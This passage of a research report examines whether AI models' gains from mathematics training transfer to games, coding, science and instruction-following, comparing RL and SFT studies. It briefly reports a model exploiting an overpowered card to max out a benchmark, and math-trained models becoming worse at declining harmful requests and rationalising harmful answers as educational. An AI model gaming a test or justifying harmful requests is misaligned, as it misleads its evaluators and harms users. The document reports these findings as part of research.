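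The results depend on strong assumptions. Only 6% of the possible pairings of test-taker and benchmark had a score, about six per test-taker, and many arrangements of the four abilities fitted those scores equally well. Repeated runs settled on different sets of abilities until the researchers assumed that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything, and that each new model in a family is probably better than the one before. With both assumptions, all ten runs produced the same four abilities, but four runs placed the human groups differently. In those four runs, the best models were still worse than the average adult at the puzzles.

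The four-ability version predicted held-out scores much better than the single-ability version did. Some of that advantage may come from the human groups, whose profile is very different from the models'. The finding is therefore compatible with Zhu's single factor, which describes only how models differ from one another.

The ranking on puzzles was soon out of date. The researchers finished at the end of August, and within weeks Astra had beaten the median person on almost every level of ARC-AGI-3. That test is newer than the ones that defined the puzzle ability and differs from them, so the gap to experts on the older puzzles may not have closed by the same amount.

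### Learning a board game by playing it

Learning from experience was the ability most clearly separate from mathematics. In Epoch AI's EBR-bench, a model repeatedly plays the opening part of Earthborne Rangers, a complicated card-based board game. The game is obscure enough that models are unlikely to have memorised it, and it needs little spatial reasoning. The model can read the rules, look up cards and keep notes, and it earns up to 21 points for completing objectives. Only its last few games count, so it can use the earlier ones to experiment.

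Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were no better after 30 games than at the start. They scored far below an experienced player's score of 20. They struggled most with handling fatigue, which removes cards from the player's deck, and a day in the game ends when the deck runs out.

| Player | Fatigue per round | Rounds per day |
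|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.6 | 15 |
| GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.1 | 7.7 |
| Random play | 3.5 | 5.3 |

The models also explored very little. Players build a deck before each game, and the strongest decks can score perhaps twice as much as the weakest, but the models kept choosing from a few of the 32 basic deck types. When Epoch AI gave them an expert's written advice, they completed only 2 to 3.5 more objectives, though a more detailed guide later helped more.

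GPT-5.5 was solving about three-quarters of Tier 4 at the time. Its large gains in mathematics had not come with the ability to improve at an unfamiliar game by practising, an ability Thorndike and Woodworth had not measured. Epoch AI took the result as evidence that training data still limit what models can do, and thought that focused training could probably raise the scores.

The gap narrowed within months. In September Astra got a perfect score on more than half of its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card, which let it skip much of the game's tactics. The best human player had used the same card. Epoch AI then banned the card after checking that the ban barely affected several other leading models, according to its *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*.

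A model may score highly because it started out better rather than because it learned, so Epoch AI compares its score after eight practice games with its score after none. The difference was zero or negative in July. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 gained five objectives from practice in one version of the test, and other leading models gained two or three. Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 were the first models to improve substantially over ten games. Only 13 people completed the human comparison.

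We would expect this late rise if gains in mathematics spread to other abilities after a delay, but also if developers had trained their models on games and note-taking, which Epoch AI thought possible. Epoch AI has seen the more capable models take better notes, which suggests that at least part of the gain came from handling long tasks better.

In another game, the strategy video game Slay the Spire, models have improved quickly but still trail top players. In six months, the best models went from struggling to win at all to winning more than 90% of games at the basic difficulty. At the hardest difficulty, the best model won 20%, compared with about 85% for top players. Mantell and Stewart note that the game is nearly ten years old, so the models knew a lot about it from training. But Astra also won 35% of games at the hardest setting of this year's sequel, so knowledge of the original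 cannot fully explain the models' performance.

### Strong and weak areas within mathematics

Language models' abilities also vary between areas of mathematics. In January 2026 Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, told Epoch AI that models were strong at proving inequalities and probably at optimisation, but "just not that good" at algebraic geometry and number theory. He said that a model asked to prove something in algebraic geometry would usually look for a similar result in the literature and add one or two steps, whereas it would make a real attempt at a combinatorics problem.

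Litt suggested two reasons. Developers could generate training data more easily for inequalities, and they employed experts in optimisation. Models could also test an inequality by writing code, which doesn't help with many geometry questions. He thought models had more knowledge than a graduate student in some fields but lacked the techniques a student with the same knowledge would have. On his account, skill at combinatorics had transferred poorly even to another branch of mathematics.

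Later results made much of Litt's description out of date. Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which belongs to number theory. By August, an AI-generated counterexample had disproved the Jacobian conjecture, a statement about polynomials in algebraic geometry. So the weak areas in January were not permanent. But a few famous results do not show that models have become equally good at every branch of mathematics, and Litt's explanation for the differences could still be right.

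In August, Gowers drew a different distinction, between counterexamples and proofs, but doubted that it was a clean one. Vinogradov's theorem states that every odd number beyond some point is the sum of three primes. Formally, one such point is a counterexample to the claim that there are infinitely many exceptions. No mathematician would call it that, because the hard part is proving something about all the larger odd numbers. Anyone who says that models are good at counterexamples therefore has to specify which part of a problem is hard.

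AI systems then proved several major statements. *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles* (Linford, 2026) reports that a research system built on an unreleased Anthropic model proved a quantum-computing conjecture from 2008 by the third day of its run. In the same month, an OpenAI system proved the Yang–Mills result, which concerns the equations physicists use for the forces inside atomic nuclei. *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work* (Linford, 2026) reports that physicists appointed by OpenAI affirmed the computer-checked version. Together with the Riemann proof, these results are strong evidence against the idea that models excel mainly at counterexamples.

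Figures from Epoch AI support Gowers's view that there was no flood of AI results by August. That month, 25% of new mathematics preprints acknowledged AI use, up from 4% in April, but only 6% credited AI with a substantial research contribution. These figures predate the autumn's proofs.

Litt thought models were uneven in mathematics much as they were elsewhere, and that the main obstacle everywhere was that they could not do any task that takes a person six months. Once they could do software projects of that size, he expected high-quality mathematical research to follow. Events since then fit this fairly well. By June 2026 models were working for weeks on MirrorCode, a test in which they rebuild real programs from scratch, some of them tens of thousands of lines long. The best model scored 56%, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The major proofs came in the following months.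 If a shared limit on long tasks had been holding back both software and mathematics, lifting it would improve both, even if progress in one did not cause progress in the other.

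## Training a model on mathematics and testing it on other tasks

AI models can improve at mathematics and software together because the same limit was holding back both, so researchers need an experiment to find out whether mathematics training itself helps with other work. They compare copies of one model that differ only in their training.

The experiment estimates *p*, the rise on another test for each point gained in mathematics, if a point means roughly the same on both tests. The estimate applies only to that model and that training, like the employer's estimate for one course.

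The choice of control matters as much here as it did in the brain-training trials. Most of the experiments start from a base model, which has only been pretrained. A base model often continues a question instead of answering it, or puts its answer where the grading program does not check. Fine-tuning on almost anything corrects some of this, so a fine-tuned model can beat the base model on many tests without reasoning any better. Comparing the two is like comparing people who did brain training with people who stayed at home. A stricter control is a copy of the base model fine-tuned for just as long on something else.

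### More than 20 models and one experiment

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known study of the question, *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, and later revised it for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). They first audited more than 20 open-weight models that other teams had trained for reasoning, comparing each with the model it came from on three groups of benchmarks.

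| Group | Benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Mathematics | MATH500 and OlympiadBench (competition problems), AIME 2024 and 2025 (a US school contest) |
| Other reasoning | LiveCodeBench (programming), GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science), ACPBench (planning), HEAD-QA (healthcare examinations) |
| Non-reasoning | CoQA (questions about a passage), IFEval (following exact instructions), HaluEval (spotting false statements), MC-TACO (common sense about time) |

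To compare models that had improved by different amounts, they defined a Transferability Index. The gain on a benchmark is the change in score as a fraction of the starting score:

gain = (score after − score before) / score before

The index for a group of tasks is the average gain in that group divided by the average gain in mathematics, times 100. An index of 100 means the group improved as much as mathematics in relative terms, and a negative index means the group got worse. Some of the results follow.

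| Model | Training | Index for other reasoning | Index for non-reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1.1-7B | SFT | −25 | −166 |
| S1.1-32B | SFT | 13 | −37 |
| OpenThinker3-7B | SFT | 26 | −28 |
| SimpleRL-7B | RL | 10 | 11 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-SimpleRL | RL | 60 | 77 |
| DAPO-Qwen-32B | RL | 16 | −7 |

Most models that improved at mathematics improved much less elsewhere. All nine SFT models with separately listed results got worse at the non-reasoning tasks, while five of the six RL models got better. However, the models in the audit are hard to compare because the teams used different data, and some did not train on mathematics alone. One RL model had an index of 263 for other reasoning, but its training data also covered subjects such as chemistry and business.

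In the second part of the study, a controlled experiment, Huan and colleagues trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, an open-weight model from Alibaba with 14 billion weights, on about 47,000 mathematics problems. The SFT copy went through correct solutions written by a larger Qwen model about one and a half times. The RL copy trained for 140 steps, making 16 attempts at each problem. The researchers concluded that the RL copy generalised well to other tasks, while SFT often damaged general abilities.

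Besides the reward, the two copies differed in whose text they trained on. The RL copy trained on text it wrote itself, which is called "on-policy" training, while the SFT copy trained on another model's text. In the ICML version, Huan and colleagues attribute transfer to on-policy training, whether the training signal comes from RL or from supervised learning. Comparing RL with SFT in such experiments therefore partly compares training on a model's own solutions with training on another model's.

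### One planning benchmark

The index is misleading for the controlled experiment. In the 2025 version of the study, the index for other reasoning is about 84 for the RL copy and 86 for the SFT copy. Those values would suggest that mathematics training passed on most of its benefit to coding, science, planning and medicine, and that the training method made no difference.

Nearly all of this comes from the planning benchmark, ACPBench, where the RL copy's score rose from 10.7% to 65.4%, a relative gain of 511%. The other three benchmarks in the group gained about 26% on average, so the average for all four is (3 × 26 + 511) / 4, or 147%. Mathematics gained about 176%, which gives an index of about 84 (147/176 × 100). Without ACPBench, the index falls to about 15 (26/176 × 100). For the SFT copy, it falls to about −0.5.

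The base model's 10.7% on ACPBench's multiple-choice questions is below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The model was probably not stating its answers in a form the marking program could read. A newer study, *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Ziheng Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), supports this explanation. It reused the mathematics data on the same base model and measured an ACPBench score of 54.3% before training and 66.1% after RL, so planning improved by about 12 points rather than 55.

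Their scores also allow a second calculation of the index on the same four benchmarks. (For mathematics they replaced OlympiadBench with OMEGA, a set of computer-generated problems.)

| Source of the scores | Training | Index for other reasoning | Index without planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huan and colleagues, 2025 version | RL | 84 | 15 |
| Huan and colleagues, 2025 version | SFT | 86 | −0.5 |
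| Ziheng Cheng and colleagues | RL | 20 | 16 |
| Ziheng Cheng and colleagues | SFT | 2 | −0.6 |

The two studies' results differ widely in the third column and match almost exactly in the last. When the planning benchmark is excluded, about a sixth of the relative gain from RL on mathematics carried over to coding, science and healthcare questions, and on average none of the gain from a short course of SFT did.

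Even this figure depends on measuring gains relative to the starting score, which gives more weight to gains from a low start. In the second study, the RL copy's AIME 2024 score rose from 14.3% to 33.1%, a gain of 131%, while its MATH500 score rose from 75.5% to 87.4%, a gain of 16%. In percentage points, the four mathematics benchmarks rose by 12 on average and the four other reasoning benchmarks by 6, which would put *p* near a half, or about a third if planning is left out. The data give no reason to prefer one of these scales, so the experiment shows that some of the gain transferred but not how much.

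### The same training on two models

Ziheng Cheng and colleagues gave the same RL training to Gemma-3-12B-IT, a Google model already trained to follow instructions. They trained both models for 200 steps and tested them on four mathematics benchmarks and 14 others. Some of the scores, in per cent, were as follows.

| Benchmark | Qwen before | Qwen after | Gemma before | Gemma after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
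| MATH500 | 75.5 | 87.4 | 80.9 | 82.9 |
| AIME 2024 | 14.3 | 33.1 | 25.9 | 28.4 |
| LiveCodeBench | 29.4 | 35.3 | 30.5 | 30.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 42.4 | 47.3 | 38.1 | 35.9 |
| ACPBench | 54.3 | 66.1 | 69.3 | 65.0 |
| ToolUse (calling outside software) | 30.9 | 22.7 | 43.3 | 52.6 |
| IFEval | 66.2 | 59.6 | 69.3 | 68.1 |
| HaluEval | 35.8 | 29.1 | 61.2 | 60.2 |
| WildGuardTest (declining harmful requests) | 74.0 | 66.3 | 77.1 | 75.9 |

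Both models improved on every mathematics benchmark, except that Gemma fell from 14.0% to 13.8% on OMEGA. Outside mathematics, Qwen improved on eight of the 14 benchmarks and Gemma on four, and the two models moved in opposite directions on eight. We would expect about seven such disagreements if the two sets of results were unrelated, so one model's response to the training did not help predict the other's.

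Some of the disagreements are probably noise. GPQA-Diamond has only 198 questions, so Gemma's two-point fall could easily be chance. Gemma also gained much less in mathematics, so it had less improvement to transfer to other tasks. But its ToolUse score rose by nine points while Qwen's fell by eight, and differences that large are harder to dismiss.

Both models became worse at following exact instructions, at spotting false statements, and on two tests of declining harmful requests. So did the copies trained by SFT and another Qwen copy trained on both mathematics and code. These declines were the most consistent side effect of the training, though they were only one or two points for Gemma under RL.

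One of the researchers' examples helps explain such losses. A ToolUse question asks for five facts about axolotls, with sources, and the correct response is a single request to a particular piece of software. The Qwen base model wrote that request and stopped. After mathematics training, the model wrote the same request, then asked for the software's output, made up further steps of the exchange and repeated the request, so its answer was marked wrong. The trained model still chose the right software, but it had developed a habit of continuing, which is useful in a long calculation but harmful in a task that requires one exact line.

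After SFT on mathematics, the Gemma copy did worse on all 14 benchmarks outside mathematics and the Qwen copy did worse on ten. Both scored zero on HaluEval and on Science, a benchmark of science questions. But the Qwen copy improved from 42.4% to 56.1% on GPQA-Diamond, another science benchmark, so it had not lost its knowledge of science. The zeros more likely came from answers that ran past the length limit or were not in the expected format. Such answers are still a failure for a user who needs a usable one, but they are weak evidence that mathematics training damages scientific reasoning.

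Another copy of Qwen trained for the same number of steps on the same mathematics problems plus 5,000 coding problems, so it saw somewhat less mathematics. As expected, it did better at coding, scoring 30.2% on CodeContests, a set of programming-competition problems, compared with 23.6% after mathematics alone. It also did better on all four mathematics benchmarks, with 46.2% on AIME 2024 compared with 33.1%. These are single runs, and a repeat might show a smaller difference. If the result holds, this model improved more at mathematics when coding problems replaced some of its mathematics training.

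### Longer training and stricter controls

SFT may look so poor because the training was too short. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B-Base on 20,480 mathematics problems with long worked solutions. After one pass through the data, they saw the same pattern as Huan and colleagues, with a large gain in mathematics, small gains on some other reasoning tasks, and losses in following instructions. When training continued to eight passes, scores outside mathematics typically fell at first, then recovered and ended above where they had started.

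Each pass took 80 training steps, so the full training run took 640. Ziheng Cheng and colleagues stopped their SFT runs at step 117. They used larger batches and somewhat different data, so the steps are not strictly equivalent, but they may well have tested their models near the bottom of the dip. Ren and colleagues also found substantial late gains in a 27-billion-weight Gemma base model, although its scores were noisier during training.

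They ran a control that most studies lack. They trained a second copy of the model on the same problems for the same number of passes, but deleted the long reasoning and kept only a summary and the answer. This copy learned how to respond to a question and was trained on plenty of mathematics, but not on extended reasoning.

| Benchmark | Base model | Short solutions | Long reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
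| AIME 2024 | 14.7 | 17.0 | 66.0 |
| LiveCodeBench | 37.5 | 40.3 | 55.1 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 44.1 | 48.3 | 63.3 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge of many subjects) | 61.8 | 69.1 | 74.4 |
| IFEval | 64.2 | 71.7 | 68.9 |
| HaluEval | 54.7 | 70.9 | 72.8 |

The model trained on long reasoning gained 18 points on HaluEval, but the copy trained on short solutions gained 16, so most of the improvement probably came from learning to answer in the expected way. The copy trained on short solutions did better on IFEval. But short solutions account for only 3 of the 18 points gained in coding (LiveCodeBench) and 4 of the 19 gained in science (GPQA-Diamond). The remaining gains came from the reasoning text and are good evidence of transfer, because the training data contained no coding or science problems.

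Ren and colleagues then gave the same schedule to a copy trained on coding problems with long reasoning, so mathematics training can be compared with direct practice. Direct practice raised the LiveCodeBench score from 37.5% to 66.9%. Mathematics training raised it to 55.1%, which is 60% of the gain from direct practice. On AIME 2024, the copy trained on code reached 60.3% and the copy trained on mathematics reached 66.0%, so code training produced 89% of the gain from mathematics training. The two sets of solutions came from different sources, so these shares are approximate. They are still far larger than any far-transfer effect in the brain-training trials, though mathematics and programming are closer to each other than a memory game is to an intelligence test.

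The result depends on the model. Given the same data, Qwen3-8B-Base, with 8 billion weights, improved from 39.7% to 48.5% on GPQA-Diamond but only from 29.1% to 31.0% on LiveCodeBench. Weaker models gained little or got worse, and tended to write longer answers without reasoning better. Training on long mathematical reasoning also made models less safe. They more often produced reasoning that justified answering harmful requests, for example by describing the answer as educational. Safety fell much less in the copy trained on short solutions.

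These findings undermine a rule that circulated among researchers in 2025, that RL generalises and SFT only memorises. On GPQA-Diamond, 640 steps of SFT raised Qwen's score by 19 points, while 200 steps of RL in Ziheng Cheng and colleagues' experiment raised it by 5. The RL run might have continued to improve, so this doesn't prove that SFT transfers better, but it does show that researchers cannot determine which method transfers from a single training schedule.

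### Training on six subjects separately

In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Zhoujun Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) used a different design, comparing mathematics with five other domains as training material: code, science, logic puzzles, tables of data, and simulation, in which the model predicts a program's behaviour without running it. They used RL to train a separate copy of a model on 3,000 problems from each domain, and a seventh copy on all 18,000. They did this with two Qwen2.5 models, of 7 and 32 billion weights, and tested the copies on 13 tasks from all six domains.

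Training in other domains improved the model's performance on mathematics, code and science, but logic, simulation and tables improved little unless the model trained on them directly. Zhoujun Cheng and colleagues suggest that pretraining had already covered mathematics, code and science heavily, so RL on almost anything could bring out what the model knew. Within each subject, training in other domains helped most on the easier tests. It helped with basic programming exercises and ordinary competition mathematics, but much less with LiveCodeBench and AIME 2024.

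On this evidence, the benefits of mathematics training can look broader than they are when researchers test only mathematics, code and science, as many studies do. Performance in those subjects also improves after training on other things, so a gain in coding after mathematics training may have little to do with mathematics in particular.

The gap is easier to see in the team's comparison of finished models. Another team had trained Open-Reasoner-Zero, a 32-billion-weight model, with RL mainly on mathematics. Zhoujun Cheng and colleagues trained Guru-32B on their full collection of 92,000 problems, starting from a Qwen2.5 base model of the same size.

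| Benchmark | Open-Reasoner-Zero | Guru-32B |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 47.5 | 34.9 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 55.7 | 50.6 |
| LiveCodeBench | 22.0 | 29.3 |
| HiTab (questions about tables) | 63.3 | 82.0 |
| Zebra puzzles | 0.5 | 45.2 |

Open-Reasoner-Zero was better than Guru-32B at contest mathematics but scored almost nothing on zebra puzzles, which give clues such as "the Norwegian lives next to the blue house" and ask who lives where. Practice explains part of the gap, because Guru-32B had trained on that kind of puzzle and Open-Reasoner-Zero had not. The other models trained on mathematics did no better on the puzzles, so mathematics alone evidently did not teach the skill, or at least did not lead the models to give answers the test could mark.

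Harder mathematics transferred less well than easier mathematics in one of the team's tests. The researchers trained one copy of the 7-billion-weight model on the whole mathematics collection and another on a subset that left out easy problems and those with doubtful answers. The copy trained on the subset scored 5.9 points higher on AIME 2024 but 9.2 points lower on HumanEval, where it solved 15 fewer of the 164 short programming exercises. Most of the other changes outside mathematics were small. The score on HiTab fell by 3.0 points, but that is only six of its 200 questions.

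The researchers chose which checkpoint, or saved stage of training, to report by its average score on the same 13 tasks, so the gains are probably somewhat larger than they would be on new tests. This favours every copy, so it should not have created the difference between the domains. In an independent study, *Breaking Barriers*, Hu and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion. They compared open-weight RL models with their base models and then ran their own training in single domains. Gains were large on tasks like the training data but inconsistent elsewhere, and they could disappear where the new domain required a different kind of reasoning.

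### Transfer within mathematics

If training a model on one part of mathematics does not help it with another, it would be surprising if it helped with law. *OMEGA* (Sun, Hu et al., 2025) introduced a benchmark to test transfer within mathematics. It uses 40 templates to generate problems in arithmetic, algebra, combinatorics, number theory, geometry and logic. Each template requires one main method, so the researchers could control exactly what they trained a model on. They fine-tuned Qwen models and tested them on three kinds of new problem.

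The first kind was a harder version of a practised problem. A model trained to count the rectangles formed by the sides and diagonals of an eight-sided figure had to do the same for a twelve-sided one. Training helped considerably, but the gains levelled off on the hardest versions and differed between areas of mathematics.

The second kind required combining two skills the model had practised separately. For instance, a model might learn to find the largest common factor of two whole numbers and to find the roots of a polynomial, then be tested on finding the greatest common divisor of *x*⁵ + *x*³ − *x*² − 1 and *x*⁴ − 3*x*² − 4. These polynomials factor as (*x*³ − 1)(*x*² + 1) and (*x*² − 4)(*x*² + 1), so the answer is the shared factor, *x*² + 1. Gains on such problems were limited.

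The third kind of test problem looked like the practised problems but needed a different approach. A training problem might ask how many five-letter words can be made from three *c*s, two *a*s and two *t*s. This is usually solved by counting the words with three *c*s (40), two *c*s (60) and one *c* (30), then adding them to get 130. The test problem asked for the number of words of length *n* from three letters when *n* − 1 copies of each are available. Working through cases becomes impractical as *n* grows, and it is much easier to count all 3ⁿ words and subtract the three that would need *n* copies of a single letter, which gives 3ⁿ − 3. Training produced little or no improvement on these problems.

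The pattern resembles Gick and Holyoak's finding that people often fail to use a solution they already have. It does not establish a limit on what language models can do, because the experiments used small models and short training, and the systems behind the proofs of 2026 evidently combined methods and found new ones. The benchmark measures how far the gains from a particular amount of training extend. These models improved much more reliably on harder versions of the same problem than on problems that required new combinations of skills. Ziheng Cheng and colleagues later used OMEGA as one of their mathematics tests. After RL on general mathematics problems, Qwen's score on it rose from 11.4% to 17.7%, while Gemma's did not improve.

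### Forecasting the gains from computing power

Ziheng Cheng and colleagues also asked whether the size of the gains is predictable. They fitted two curves to the scores that Qwen reached during the first 200 steps of RL. In the simpler one, the score rises by the same number of points each time the amount of training doubles:

*R* = *R*₀ + *B* ln(*C*/*C*₀)

Here *R*₀ is the base model's score, *C* is the amount of training, *C*₀ is the amount at which the fitted line crosses the base score, and *B* sets how steeply scores rise. The other curve is S-shaped and flattens at a ceiling. The table gives the simpler curve's fit for the copy trained on mathematics alone, with training measured in steps. Doubling the training raises the score on this curve by *B* ln 2 points, and *R*² is the share of the variation in scores that the curve explains.

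| Benchmark | Points gained per doubling | *R*² |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 2.6 | 0.98 |
| AIME 2024 | 5.4 | 0.98 |
| AIME 2025 | 3.6 | 0.90 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1.1 | 0.87 |
| ACPBench | 4.3 | 0.83 |

A flexible curve can easily fit past scores, so the researchers tested the curves' predictions by continuing the training to step 350, which nearly doubled the computing time. Scores on the mathematics benchmarks stayed close to the curves. The predictions were less reliable for coding and planning, and scores on individual benchmarks deviated more than their average did. Progress also slowed on several tests for the copy trained on mathematics and code, so the simpler curve predicted scores that were too high.

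Earlier work had tested such curves only on new problems of the same kind as the training data. This check on other domains is therefore more relevant to the forecast claim, and its results suggest that progress in mathematics training is a poor guide to future coding or planning scores. Each doubling of mathematics training added about five points on AIME 2024 and about one on LiveCodeBench, and the LiveCodeBench estimate was less certain.

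### Small models and first lessons

Nearly all of this evidence comes from short training runs on open-weight models with 7 to 32 billion weights, mostly Qwen models. The companies that build the strongest models have far more computing power and publish few experiments of this kind. It is unclear whether their models would transfer more or less. Ren and colleagues found that stronger models transferred more, which suggests that the best models of 2026 might transfer more still. However, Zhoujun Cheng and colleagues found highly similar patterns in their models of 7 and 32 billion weights, and the larger one still needed training data specific to logic puzzles and tables.

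A model's starting point may matter more than its size. Most of the experiments begin with a base model, which has had no training in long reasoning and first gets some through mathematics. Much of what carries over could be the benefit of that first exposure, since Ren and colleagues' copy trained on code benefited almost as much. A company that adds mathematics training to a model like GPT-6 Astra is starting with one that has already been trained in long reasoning. Gemma-3-12B-IT is the closer comparison in these studies, because Google had already trained it well beyond the base stage. The additional mathematics training raised its MATH500 score by 2 points, but its scores fell on 10 of the 14 benchmarks outside mathematics.

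## Why training carries over in some cases and not in others

Training on the same mathematics problems improved a Qwen model's coding but lowered a Gemma model's scores on most tasks outside mathematics. Researchers have looked for the reason in the models' internals and in the text the models write. Proposed explanations include how far training moves a model from its starting point, which ways of solving a problem it makes more likely, and which reasoning steps different subjects share.

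### How far training moves a model

A language model uses the same weights for everything, so training that changes its answers to mathematics problems can also change how it follows instructions. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan and colleagues measured this side effect, which they call drift, in three copies of Qwen3-14B-Base that they had trained, one with RL, one with SFT on long reasoning, and one with SFT on short solutions.

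Each layer of a network turns the text into long lists of numbers, called the model's internal representation. The researchers ran the same questions through the base model and a trained copy, and used principal component analysis to reduce each list to two numbers. They averaged these over questions and layers to get one point per model. The drift is the distance between the two points, in arbitrary units.

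| Training | Mathematics | Other reasoning | Non-reasoning tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on short solutions | 21.4 | 10.9 | 113.7 |
| SFT on long reasoning | 19.2 | 6.7 | 38.2 |
| RL | 8.5 | 3.5 | 36.9 |

RL moved the representation least in every column, but in the last column the shift was almost as large as for SFT on long reasoning. On the tasks in that column, the average score fell from 45.7% to 21.1% after SFT and rose to 53.2% after RL. This measure of drift therefore cannot explain why the SFT copy lost abilities and the RL copy did not.

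Huan and colleagues also measured drift in the model's word probabilities, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the base model gives the next word *w* a probability *p*(*w*) and the trained copy gives it *q*(*w*), the divergence is

KL = Σ *p*(*w*) ln(*p*(*w*)/*q*(*w*))

Suppose the base model gives two possible words a probability of 0.5 each. If training changes these to 0.6 and 0.4, the divergence is 0.02. If it changes them to 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence is 0.51. On the MATH500 problems, the divergence was 0.372 for the copy trained on short solutions and 0.084 for the RL copy. On the instruction-following benchmark IFEval, it was 0.283 and 0.019, respectively.

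The researchers also checked how highly the base model would have ranked each word that a trained copy wrote. The average shift in rank was 10.6 places for the copy trained on short solutions and 0.98 for the RL copy. When the prompt asked for a resignation email, 14 words shifted in the RL copy's response and 158 in an SFT copy's. Many of the 158 were words like "Wait" and "Alternatively", which belong in a long calculation. The SFT response was probably much longer, which would exaggerate the difference between the counts.

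### Learning from its own outputs

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, tested whether drift in a model's word probabilities predicts forgetting. They trained a small Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of outside software, trying dozens of settings for both RL and SFT. As the model improved at the new task, its scores on unrelated benchmarks hardly changed with RL but fell with SFT, most sharply after mathematics training.

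For a more precise test, the researchers used a small image network that had learned to sort handwritten digits into odd and even and to recognise pictures of clothing. They continued its training on the digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothing. The KL divergence on the digits explained 96% of the variation in forgetting. Changes in the network's weights explained 34% to 58%, and changes in its internal representation explained 52% to 55%. In the language models, the divergence explained 71%.

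Any even digit counted as correct for an even image, so many sets of answers were equally correct. The researchers found the correct set closest to the network's existing answers and trained on it with SFT. This network forgot less than the one trained with RL, so RL's advantage comes from staying close to the original model, not from the reward itself.

RL keeps a model close to its original behavior because the model learns from text it already tends to write. Suppose a model solves a problem by method X with probability 0.3 and by method Y with probability 0.1, and fails the rest of the time. Keeping only its successful attempts gives X a probability of 0.75 and Y a probability of 0.25. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that this is the smallest change that makes every answer correct, measured by KL divergence from the new probabilities to the old. The divergence here is ln(1/0.4), or 0.92.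 Imitating a teacher who used only method Y would require a change of ln(1/0.1), or 2.30, and imitating one who used an unfamiliar method would require a larger change.

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) found the same contrast in Llama and Qwen models. When they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on an arithmetic game, SFT on a larger model's answers raised its game score by 25.5 points but lowered its average on other tasks by 36.4 points. RL raised the game score by 60.4 points without lowering that average. Removing the usual penalty for moving away from the original model made little difference in most cases, and a simpler RL method also caused little forgetting. All of these RL methods trained the model on its own current outputs.

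Another experiment, by Chen and colleagues, complicates the explanation. They used SFT to train a model on correct answers it had produced before training. This is close to the smallest change in Shenfeld and colleagues' proof, yet the model forgot a great deal. When the researchers collected fresh answers at the start of each pass through the data, it forgot little or nothing. They also report that KL divergence and forgetting were not always linked in their experiments. One possible reason is that repeated training on a fixed set of answers pushes a model well past merely preferring them.

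In any case, drift explains why a model loses abilities, not why it gains them. A model that never changed would forget nothing, but it would not improve either. Shenfeld and colleagues say they cannot yet explain why a larger shift on the new task disrupts older knowledge.

### Choosing a strategy

Ziheng Cheng and colleagues, who trained the Qwen and Gemma models, offer an explanation that covers both gains and losses. They treat an answer as two steps: the model chooses a strategy, such as simplifying an equation or searching through every case, and then carries it out. The probability of an answer by a given strategy is the product

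π(strategy | problem) × π(answer | problem, strategy)

In their theory, RL on a set of problems favours the strategies that work on them. On a new problem, the model keeps the strategies with the most support from similar training problems, and their relative probabilities stay as they were. If *S* is the set of favoured strategies, *M* is the set that works on the new problem, and π₀ is the base model's probability, then

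P(choosing a strategy that works, after RL) = π₀(*S* ∩ *M*) / π₀(*S*)

Suppose a base model uses strategies A, B and C with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and training favours A and B. The base model's total probability of using a favoured strategy, π₀(*S*), is then 0.8.

| Strategies that work on the new task | Chance before training | Chance after training |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625 |
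| B | 0.3 | 0.3 / 0.8 = 0.375 |
| C | 0.2 | 0 |
| B or C | 0.5 | 0.3 / 0.8 = 0.375 |

The same training improves performance on a task that needs B and ruins it on one that needs C. On a task that either B or C can solve, the chance of success falls even though B has become more likely.

The zero effect applies to training that continues until the probabilities settle. Before that, the effect depends on how much the new problem overlaps with the training problem in the model's internal representation. Suppose only two strategies exist, each with a probability of 0.5 on both problems, and training raises one of them to 0.9 on the training problem. Its odds on that problem rise from 1 to 9. If the overlap is 0.5, its odds on the new problem rise by a factor of the square root of 9, to 3, and its probability rises to 0.75. With no overlap, its probability on the new problem stays at 0.5.

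According to the theory, SFT instead reinforces only the strategies that the teacher demonstrates. If the teacher always uses A, strategies B and C disappear, even though B also gives right answers. Ziheng Cheng and colleagues suggest that this is why SFT on solutions by a larger Qwen model harmed Gemma more than it harmed the smaller Qwen model, whose habits were probably closer to the teacher's. This explanation is plausible, but testing it would require a Gemma teacher as well.

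### Evidence from the solutions

To see whether RL changes strategies in practice, Ziheng Cheng and colleagues compared the Qwen base model with the copy trained on mathematics. Each model answered each of 240 questions in mathematics, science and programming 16 times. A language model described the strategy, or "route", in each response and grouped responses with the same route. Another model checked the groups.

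The base model used an average of 3.24 routes per question, and the trained copy used 2.66 (95% interval for the difference: 0.38 to 0.78). For example, one programming question asks for the smallest difference between two numbers that are at least a certain distance apart in a list. In 16 attempts, the base model used a fast search on a sorted list eight times and slower methods eight times. The trained copy used the fast search all 16 times.

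Of the trained copy's responses, 12.7% followed a route that did not appear in the base model's 16 responses to the same question. These routes may not be new, because a route that the base model uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 responses. A second batch of 16 base-model responses would be a useful comparison, since it would also contain some routes missing from the first.

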